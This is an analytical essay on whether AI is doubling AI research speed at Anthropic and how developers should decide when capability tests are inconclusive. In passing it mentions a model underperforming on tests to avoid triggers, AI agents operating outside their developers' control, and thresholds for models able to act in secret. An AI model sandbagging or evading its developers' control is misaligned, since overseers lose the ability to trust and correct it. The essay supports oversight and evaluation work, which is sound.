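METR examined this survey in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, and found that after the follow-up, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one of the five had still not directly answered the question. Anthropic said this person "was clearly answering something different". METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, though METR saw only summaries of the conversations.

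The answer options were a bigger problem, because the most sceptical was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had believed there was a 40% chance that Opus 4.6 could soon replace a junior colleague, they would all have ticked that box, and Anthropic could have reported the same zero. Staff also read at the start that the survey was a main input into ruling the next safety level in or out, and the key table was about capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR doubts that people can judge AI's effect on their own work at all, because developers in its trials misjudged it.

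In the summary of its May 2026 review, METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the original risk report. It accepted the conclusion because it had since run its own evaluations of Opus 4.6, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating an important field of research. Those were reasonable grounds for accepting the conclusion, but Anthropic did not have that evidence when it had to decide in February.

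METR also objected that the survey asked whether AI could replace researchers, not how much it sped up their research. If AI wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results, while people only chose the direction of the research, no researcher would be fully replaced, yet progress could be several times faster. The same objection applies to CoBench, a benchmark on which 85% stands for full substitution. Anthropic's internal Model 2 scored 62.8%, which suggests that people still do part of the work but doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done.

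### From faster researchers to faster progress

Companies have plenty of figures on how much more their staff produce. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but calls that figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR has argued that, on standard economic assumptions, eight times the code still implies that coding agents more than double what a researcher gets done.

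Another claim was that Mythos Preview made Anthropic's employees four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* tries to specify what this would mean. One straightforward interpretation is that Anthropic would do just as well with no AI assistance if its technical staff worked four times as fast, including in meetings and when thinking. Redwood Research considered a fourfold gain in that sense very unlikely.

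Even a correct productivity figure would not give the pace of progress, because researchers are only one of the things that progress depends on. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the steps. Capabilities grow with the computing power used for training and with better algorithms, and AI assistance mainly speeds up the algorithms. In Anthropic's example, where computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a year, doubling the pace means a factor of 81. If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms have to supply the rest:

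$$\frac{81}{3} = 27 = 3^3$$

Three years of algorithmic progress would have to happen in one year. Cotra puts the required speed-up at two to three times, allowing for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration comes from AI.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, and only labour speeds up, the gain in labour must be the square of the gain in algorithms, which gives four to nine times. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. The estimate is very uncertain but close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff informally report for its internal models.

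The same simple model, run in reverse, shows how little a staff survey can establish. A fourfold gain in labour would double the speed of algorithmic progress, so algorithms would improve ninefold in a year and capabilities 27-fold. That is one and a half times the old pace, well short of the threshold. If Anthropic had also given its researchers four times the computing power for experiments, the same gain in labour would take it past the threshold. Staff asked how much faster they feel would give the same answer in both cases.

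### The slope of a capability index

A more direct approach is to measure the models rather than the researchers who build them. Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI, which gives each model a single score. The scores form a rough line when plotted against time, and a steeper line means faster progress.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. That is almost exactly the threshold, and the estimate depends on which models the analyst includes. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) notes that a system card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models gave a figure of about 1.7, and that adding recent internal models raised it to 1.9. Someone who saw only the public models could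 argue that capabilities jumped once, when Mythos arrived, and otherwise improved at the old rate.

Over a single year, a one-off jump is easy to confuse with a steeper slope. Suppose a company's index used to rise 15 points a year and now rises 29, which is 1.9 times as fast. If the slope has steepened that much, the index will rise another 29 points next year. If five of this year's 29 points came from a one-off change, such as a move to a larger kind of model, the underlying rise is 24 points, or 1.6 times the old rate, and the index will rise 24 points next year unless there is another jump. When dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph without the Sonnet models, a jump at Mythos followed by a slope of 1.63 times the old one also matched the data well. This is an informal exercise by a forum commenter, and METR argues in its assessment against a jump being the whole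 explanation.

| How the analyst measures the slope | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including internal ones (METR) | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same data under other reasonable choices (METR) | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included (METR) | 1.4 times |
| A jump at Mythos, then a new slope (dprkay) | 1.63 times after the jump |

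METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The first explanation would be a reason to trust the 1.9 less, and the second a reason to trust it more.

The result also depends on the earlier period used for comparison. METR compares the past year with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. The baseline in Anthropic's policy is the fastest rate the company sustained without much help from AI. An average over 19 months may be lower than that, which would overstate the speed-up. But AI may already have been helping somewhat by 2025. If so, the rate without AI was lower than the average, and the true speed-up is larger.

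Lewis's objection to benchmark scores also applies here, since a point on the index may represent less ability at the top of the scale than lower down. METR points out that the benchmarks behind the index are increasingly saturated. This makes the newest scores the least reliable, and the new slope depends on them.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The index was the part METR could publish. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November, after 11 weeks of work by the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training, staff numbers and AI use, but they did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

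METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Some well-informed outsiders had expected a smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

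METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, though it thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which counts against the simplest explanation of a jump at Mythos. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, but researchers told METR of "signs of life".

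Training is not the only thing that uses computing power, however. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become faster has every reason to give them more computing power for experiments, since otherwise their extra ideas would wait in a queue. He uses a model of Greenblatt's in which progress in software is proportional to

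$$(\text{labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{experimental computing power})^{0.45}$$

If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the combined effect (measured in logarithms). Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives 44%, which agrees with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share falls below half.

Whether this matters depends on why Anthropic bought the extra computing power. If it did so because AI had made its researchers faster, one could fairly credit AI with the whole increase, but if it would have bought the computing power anyway, Tadepalli's lower share is right. The threshold requires only that AI "plausibly" account for much of the doubling, so one could argue either that a 44% share meets it or that it doesn't.

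Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. That is a good reason for secrecy on this subject, because a detailed account of what speeds up AI research would help developers speed up their own.

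Readers have some reason to trust METR about the evidence they cannot see. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR relies on donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, although it accepts free use of their models. METR also disclosed that a team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that it could lose access in future because of its willingness to criticise redactions. Even publishing everything might not have settled the matter, because METR writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together.

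### "Not yet" in August, about twice in November

Anthropic's August risk report said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had become less confident of this because its task-based tests were saturating. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was much less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also said that an overall speed-up of more than two was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

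Reporting 1.97 as "not yet 2" is accurate but misleading, since no available method could tell the two apart. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, which Anthropic treats as an early warning.

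Some of the apparent disagreement may come from the use of different baselines. Anthropic's August statement, as Benzinga describes it, compared the pace of work with what it would be without AI, while METR's November figure compares the present pace with the past. If METR's best guesses are right, progress is twice as fast as before and about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, so both statements could be true of the same company in the same month.

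The rest is uncertainty. Two is almost exactly in the middle of the range of 1.3 to 3 on a multiplicative scale. If the range fairly summarizes what METR knows, the true figure is about as likely to be above two as below it, so anyone who announced which side of the threshold Anthropic was on would have roughly an even chance of being wrong.

The index can't settle whether AI has doubled the pace of research because its estimated speed-up, 1.9, is so close to the threshold of 2. With a margin of error in the same proportion, an estimate of 1.3 would have had an upper limit of about 1.9, and METR could have ruled out a doubling. An estimate of 3 would have had a lower limit of about 2.4, enough to confirm one. To rule out a doubling with an estimate of 1.9, METR would have to shrink the upper margin from 47% to 5%. Margins of error shrink with the square root of the amount of data, so this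 would take nearly 60 times as many independent results, and Anthropic doesn't release that many models. More data also wouldn't remove the spread from 1.1 to 2.9 that comes from reasonable choices about how to do the analysis.

Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. Her view fits the central estimates, and the word "plausibly" in the policy sets a low bar for AI's role, but the interval supports her view less strongly.

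Anthropic avoided the difficulty by using the part of its policy that covers expected progress. An earlier version of its investor prospectus had said that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November Anthropic declared the threshold met. According to Zinner, it based this on the models it expects to build and its rate of progress, not on what its current models have shown. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, said that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

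It can be easier to forecast that AI will double the pace of research than to measure whether it already has. If the pace at the company is near double and still rising, it will probably pass double soon, if it hasn't already. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic's redactions include METR's analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can check even less of the forecast than of the estimate of the current pace.

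### Data that would narrow the estimate

The pace is the easiest of the three quantities to measure. In its May review, METR recommended that Anthropic track how efficient its algorithms are over time. If the computing power needed to reach a fixed score used to fall threefold each year and now falls ninefold, the pace of algorithmic progress has doubled. This comparison doesn't assume that all points on an index are equal. METR saw Anthropic's estimates of this kind but could not publish them. Scores for more internal models, on benchmarks they have not saturated, would help distinguish a one-time jump from a faster rate of progress.

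Records of how much computing power goes to experiments would test Tadepalli's argument, particularly if they showed whether the company had planned the increase before its researchers got faster. METR had intended to check a related question, how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that check halfway through.

Evidence from outside Anthropic is easier to get but less relevant. METR's researchers have studied whether discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms are coming faster, and who makes the improvements in a public contest to train a small language model quickly. Amy Deng used 5,305 records of METR staff working with Claude Code to estimate an upper limit on how much time AI saves. These studies can show whether a twofold speed-up is believable, but Anthropic's staff use stronger models than the public has.

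The pace of research without AI will remain the hardest thing to measure. A company could randomly assign research projects to people with and without AI, but METR's trials with developers ran into trouble because many of them would no longer work without it. Comparing the newest model with an older one is more practical and would show how much the latest improvements add. However, this comparison still measures how fast people complete projects, and converting that into the pace of AI progress requires an assumption about how labour and computing power combine. Without extra computing power for experiments, tripling the speed of algorithmic progress takes about seven times the labour using the exponents in Greenblatt's model, or nine times if labour and computing power are weighted equally.

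## Deciding when tests cannot settle the question

A developer that cannot tell whether its model has crossed a threshold still has to choose whether to release the model, add safeguards or hold it back. The choice depends on how likely each mistake is and how bad it would be. Two developers with the same test results can reasonably decide differently if one can add safeguards in a week and the other would have to delay a product by a year.

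### Acting on a probability

Suppose stronger safeguards cost *C* and would avoid harm worth *H* if the model has crossed the threshold. The developer pays *C* either way, but the safeguards avoid the harm only if the model really has crossed, which has probability *p*. Acting is worthwhile when

$$pH > C, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{C}{H}$$

In the earlier example, a model that the tests did not flag still had a 12.5% chance of being past the threshold. At that probability, the developer should add the safeguards if the harm they would prevent is more than eight times their cost.

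The harm avoided is usually much smaller than the catastrophe, because most models past a threshold will never cause one. Suppose that crossing the threshold adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of an attack that does $100 billion of damage, and that filters and tighter security would stop 80% of the added risk. They would then avoid an expected $800 million of harm a year. If they cost $50 million a year, they are worthwhile whenever the probability that the model has crossed the threshold is above about 6%. A halt would remove all the added risk, worth $1 billion a year, but if it cost $5 billion a year in lost benefits, it would not be worthwhile even if the model had certainly crossed. If the attack instead caused a pandemic that did $10 trillion of damage, the same halt would be worthwhile at any probability above 5%.

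Nobody can estimate such harms to within a factor of ten, so a developer can rarely decide by the rule alone. The rule does show that a developer should not demand the same level of proof for every response. Suspicion is enough to justify adding an inexpensive filter, but a halt needs either stronger evidence or a much larger possible harm.

The developer can also test again before deciding. A second, independent test as good as the one in the earlier example would lower the 12.5% probability to about 4.5% if it raised no flag and increase it to 50% if it did. The result can change the decision only if the harm avoided is between two and 22 times the cost of the safeguards. Above 22 times, the developer should add them whatever the result, and waiting only leaves the model unprotected for longer.

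The two kinds of mistake harm different people. If a developer puts safeguards on a harmless model, it loses some sales and its customers lose some useful answers. If it releases a dangerous model without safeguards, the victims of an attack may never have used the product. Suppose safeguards on a dangerous model would prevent harm 40 times their cost, but the developer would bear only a tenth of that harm, through lawsuits and lost business. Counting everyone's losses, it should add safeguards if the probability that the model is dangerous is above 2.5%. Counting only its own losses, it would wait until 25%, so at 12.5% it would release the model without safeguards.

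Competition makes developers even more reluctant. Anthropic argues in its current policy that if one company paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. In terms of the rule, a company acting alone avoids less harm than it would if everyone acted. The argument is sound within limits, but every leading developer can make it, and if they all do, nobody pauses. It is also a stronger argument against a halt than against filters. A company that halts could lose its place among the leaders, but so far no company has lost its place by using filters.

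### Safety margins and early alarms

A developer that waits for a test to show that a model has crossed the threshold will usually act too late, so it needs a safety margin between the test result that triggers action and the threshold. The margin has to account for how much models can improve before the next test, how long safeguards take to prepare, and how far the test may underestimate the model.

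METR's time horizons show how large this can get. At the latest rate, they double every 3.6 months. If a developer tests every six months, ability grows between tests by a factor of

$$2^{6/3.6} \approx 3.2$$

If the threshold were a time horizon of 100 hours, a developer that tests every six months would have to act at about 31 hours. It would have to act earlier if its safeguards were not ready or its measurements might be too low.

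| Time between tests | Time to prepare safeguards | Possible underestimate | Act at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | None | None | 31 hours |
| 6 months | 3 months | None | 18 hours |
| 6 months | 3 months | Twofold | 9 hours |
| 1 month | 3 months | None | 46 hours |

The best public models had reached 27 hours by November 2026. A developer with finished safeguards could have waited a little longer, but one that needed three months to build them would already have been late. The table assumes steady progress. If the doubling time fell to two and a half months, ability would grow fivefold between tests held six months apart, and even a developer with finished safeguards would have to act at 19 hours.

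Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes margins of this kind. For each critical capability level, Google DeepMind's name for a threshold, the company sets an "alert threshold" meant to warn that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. When a model sets off the alert, Google works out how close the model is to the critical level and plans a response. Google may also test more often or adjust the alerts if progress speeds up. In April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" for significant but less than severe risks, which give a further warning before a model reaches the critical level.

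Google may also respond to an alert by moving the alert threshold, if it judges that the risks remain acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This is reasonable when the threshold was set too low, because people start to ignore alerts that every harmless model triggers. But Google itself sets the threshold, decides whether an alert was false and resets the threshold. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, considers it an improvement overall but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

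Anthropic's first policy included a numerical margin, a sixfold buffer in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms). In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this buffer and that its methods could not predict buffers with confidence. It replaced the number with a requirement for informal estimates of how further progress would affect its models' scores.

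At the same time, Anthropic lengthened the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had forced its teams to put frequency ahead of quality. At the current pace, the longer interval would raise the growth between tests from 1.8 times to 3.2 times. Better tests may justify this, but only if the developer widens the margin to match. Anthropic now also publishes a separate analysis whenever it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, which helps when a model is released between scheduled reports.

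### Stronger safeguards without proof

When the evidence is unclear, what happens next depends on where a developer puts the burden of proof. The developer can leave its safeguards as they are until someone shows that a model is dangerous, or use stronger ones until someone shows that it is safe. The version of Anthropic's policy in force in May 2025 took the second approach, allowing the company to keep its ordinary safeguards only if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

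That month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, although it had not determined whether the model needed them. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had started preparing them because it expected one of its next models to reach the threshold. Anthropic said it might remove them if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

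The safeguards included classifiers that blocked a narrow class of dangerous information. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights. One control limited how fast data could leave the computers that held the weights. Because the files are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them at that speed, which gives the company a chance to notice.

OpenAI made a similar choice two months later, when it rated ChatGPT agent "High" as a precaution. Both companies responded with safeguards they could sustain, and the possible harm was enormous. The decision rule most clearly favours acting early under these conditions.

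Such caution still has drawbacks. Anthropic reported that its classifiers needed moderately more computing power and could block some legitimate questions. A biologist whose legitimate question is refused loses a useful tool and gains nothing from the protection. Better design can reduce this problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes one model released in two forms. When Fable 5, the public form, detects a risky topic in biology or cybersecurity, Anthropic's apps pass the request to an older Opus model and tell the user, so a false alarm leads to a somewhat weaker answer rather than a refusal. A few vetted partners get Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted.

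Adopting safeguards under uncertainty also has a political drawback. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. When it adopted safeguards because it was unsure, it could offer them only that uncertainty, which made a weak case.

Safeguards can also fail to cover everyone even after they are switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic's classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. Between May 2025 and April 2026, about 50,000 people had access to these unfiltered models. Nobody noticed, because the setting that disabled the blocking also disabled the record of flagged messages.

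Anthropic later had a Claude model search all the messages these people had sent, and it flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing, and staff who read those 62 found no clearly concerning misuse. The gap probably did little harm, but for eleven months the company overestimated how much protection its precaution provided. A developer that makes this mistake will also overestimate the harm avoided when it applies the decision rule.

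This approach may not extend to the highest thresholds, because a developer cannot adopt a safeguard as a precaution if nobody knows how to build it. A single company could implement ASL-3, but Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND which found that security against the most capable governments is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

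### Rewriting the threshold

If tests cannot settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, the developer may decide that the threshold was badly written. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" threat actors to develop them. On 26 May 2026, Anthropic changed it to cover models that can "functionally substitute" for the scarce human experts such a project would otherwise need.

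Two weeks later, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and judged that they did not cross the new threshold. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift" well-resourced threat actors. On a natural reading, such a model would have crossed the threshold as Anthropic worded it three weeks earlier.

The best defence of the change is that the old wording was too broad. A good search engine or a capable programming assistant helps a weapons team significantly. If a shortage of world-leading specialists is the main barrier to new weapons, a threshold about replacing those specialists is closer to the danger. Anthropic gave roughly this reason when it said the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern". A developer should be able to correct a threshold it wrote before it understood the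 risk.

But thezvi points out that the new threshold covers only one route to a novel weapon. A model that can't replace a specialist might still let a team that already has one work five times as fast, or let ten teams try where only one could before. He accepts that developers must sometimes loosen their rules, because a rule that nobody could loosen would have to be lenient from the start. But he wants them to need a much stronger justification for doing so, especially when a model is about to test the rule.

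The rewording seems to have changed Anthropic's verdict more than its safeguards. The public version of the model came with new biology classifiers, and the policy calls for protections at least as strong as ASL-3 whether or not a model crosses the novel-weapons threshold. Still, The Next Web reports that Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards on one public model in 2026. Outsiders have less basis for judging whether such a decision was sound when the threshold has also changed.

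Anthropic has also revised its research threshold repeatedly. On 10 February 2026 it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher, but that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, its new policy dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one about the pace of progress. Anthropic declared the higher threshold met that November, so the revisions did not let it avoid announcing a crossing altogether. Such changes would be easier to trust if developers published their verdicts under both the old and new wording for any model already in training.

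### Risk reports in place of pass or fail

Since February 2026, Anthropic has relied less on thresholds and more on risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Each report covers what the models can do, how someone could use them to cause a catastrophe, which safeguards are in place and how much risk remains. Anthropic must also say whether it has crossed any of its thresholds and why the benefits justify continuing. The chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision. If they rely heavily on the argument that competitors' models are just as dangerous, the board must also approve the decision.

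A risk report suits the decision better than a verdict of "below the threshold" because it covers the safeguards and the size of the harm as well as the model's ability. A company may also be more honest in a risk report. Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring a threshold crossed could trigger very expensive measures or a pause, and GovAI explains that this gave the company a reason not to declare it. Risk reports also cover models that a company uses internally and never releases.

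In exchange, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause. GovAI worries that a report that finds the risk unacceptable but justifies deployment anyway will cause less alarm than a pause would have. No level of risk in the report obliges the company to stop. Because Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress, outsiders have to trust its account of both the risk and the benefits.

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. It thought its own arguments probably still supported "very low". A pass-or-fail threshold cannot record that kind of doubt. Anthropic also corrected its February rating from "very low" to "low", because the earlier report had overlooked the contractors' unfiltered access. But these ratings have no fixed consequences, so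 readers cannot tell what Anthropic would do differently if the risk were "moderate".

thezvi, who had doubted that the reports would be useful, now welcomes them because they disclose failures that Anthropic could have kept secret. He also complains that in several places the August report concedes a version of his objection and then leaves its conclusion unchanged. A long report can contain every important doubt and still reach the answer its publisher prefers.

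### Outside assessors with inside access

An outside assessor can see evidence that the public cannot, and loses no sales if a release is late. METR, for example, had non-public material when it found that Anthropic's February conclusion on automated research was inadequately supported (METR, 2026). A reader of the public version could have suspected this but could not have ruled out that the redacted parts contained the missing support.

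METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot involving Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It assessed the risk that AI agents used inside these companies would operate outside their developers' control. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. In its November assessment of Anthropic's research, by contrast, most of the evidence METR found most informative stayed secret. The value of an outside assessment therefore depends heavily on what the developer lets the assessor publish.

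Anthropic requires an outside review of a report in only two cases. The first is when the report covers a model that crosses the company's research threshold and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge the conclusion. The second is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, demands a review, which it had not done when the August report came out. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. They get the report within a week of the board receiving it and have about 30 days to comment, so their criticism may arrive after the decision.

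A company can also pick the least demanding assessor. In a June proposal for governments, Anthropic (2026) calls this "evaluator shopping". It suggests that an agency rate assessors on the rigour of their public reasoning and assign the best ones to companies at random. Governments could pay the assessors, or companies could pay them through a common fund. The proposal would also let an agency fine a developer or block its releases, or ask a court to do so, if the developer's models pose a significant risk of catastrophe even with their safeguards.

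An independent assessor who runs the same saturated benchmarks as the developer will get the same uninformative scores. The assessor can still add the judgment of someone who does not profit from the answer, which matters most when the scores don't settle the question.

### Triggers that need no capability test

Governments can avoid some of these problems by tying obligations to facts that are easier to check. Anthropic proposes to cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. An inspector can check these figures against computing records and accounts. A model cannot lower them by underperforming on a test. The developer also knows before training starts whether the rules will apply.

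Computing power, however, is only loosely related to danger. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example, a model that needs 10²⁵ operations today will need about a ninth as many in two years and fall well below the limit. Anthropic acknowledges that this may happen and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense, but such a threshold would bring back the problem of measuring capabilities. A small model trained mainly on biological data could also be dangerous without coming near the limit, and a very large model might be harmless.

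These errors matter less than they seem to, because the proposal uses computing power to decide which companies must test their models, publish the results and let an assessor in, not to decide which models are dangerous. Under the decision rule, a light obligation is justified even if only a small share of the models it covers are dangerous, but the same trigger would be a poor reason for a halt.

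A trigger can also depend on how people use a model. Anthropic must include an internal model in its risk reports if it deploys the model for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Its threshold for misaligned models applies to models that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate ability to act on their own and in secret. A developer can check which computer systems a model can change without running a benchmark. It could use such triggers to limit a model's access until it understands the model better. These triggers would do little to reduce the risk from stolen weights, because the thief would decide how to use the model.

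Incidents can also be triggers. Anthropic's proposal would give developers 15 days to report a theft of weights or a loss of control that hurt someone. An incident is much harder to dispute than a test score, but it comes too late to protect the people it harmed.

### Are redrawn red lines worse than none?

Some AI safety researchers have concluded that red lines without enforcement do more harm than good. In their view, when an AI gains a new capability, people usually argue about whether it crosses the line while the companies carry on. Each line that a company crosses without consequence makes the next one easier to ignore. Eventually, even an attack that kills dozens of people might be treated as one more crossed line instead of an obvious reason to stop. These researchers would rather draw a few lines that governments will enforce and give up on the rest.

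Others reply that giving up on red lines solves nothing, since people break laws against murder and nobody concludes that those laws are useless. They think the lines should restrict what developers do, such as releasing a model without certain safety tests, instead of describing abilities that a model might turn out to have. A regulator can check such a rule without knowing exactly how capable the model is. They also think it is useful to know when a company ignores or moves a line.

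thezvi takes the companies' thresholds "seriously" but no longer "literally". He expects a developer to find a way round a threshold that a seemingly harmless model has technically crossed, and to act if an obviously risky model is technically below one. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made good decisions about what to release. But he would like them to honour their thresholds even when it seems silly, because companies in a hurry to release a model are good at finding reasons why a commitment should not count. GovAI is more forgiving. It prefers an honest change to a promise that nobody will keep, though it fears that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

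The novel-weapons threshold gives some support to those who would keep setting thresholds, since even one that changes is better as a public record than none. Outsiders could see that Mythos 5 probably met the old wording, but only because Anthropic had published that wording and the date it changed. Without a written threshold, the company could have reached the same decision and nobody would have had anything to compare it with.

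A developer's own framework is much less useful as a restraint, and it could be worse than no framework if governments mistake it for one. California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, but a developer that rewrites a threshold before releasing a model has not broken the framework. To close that gap, lawmakers could require an outside body to approve any loosening of a threshold, or keep the old wording in force for models already in training.
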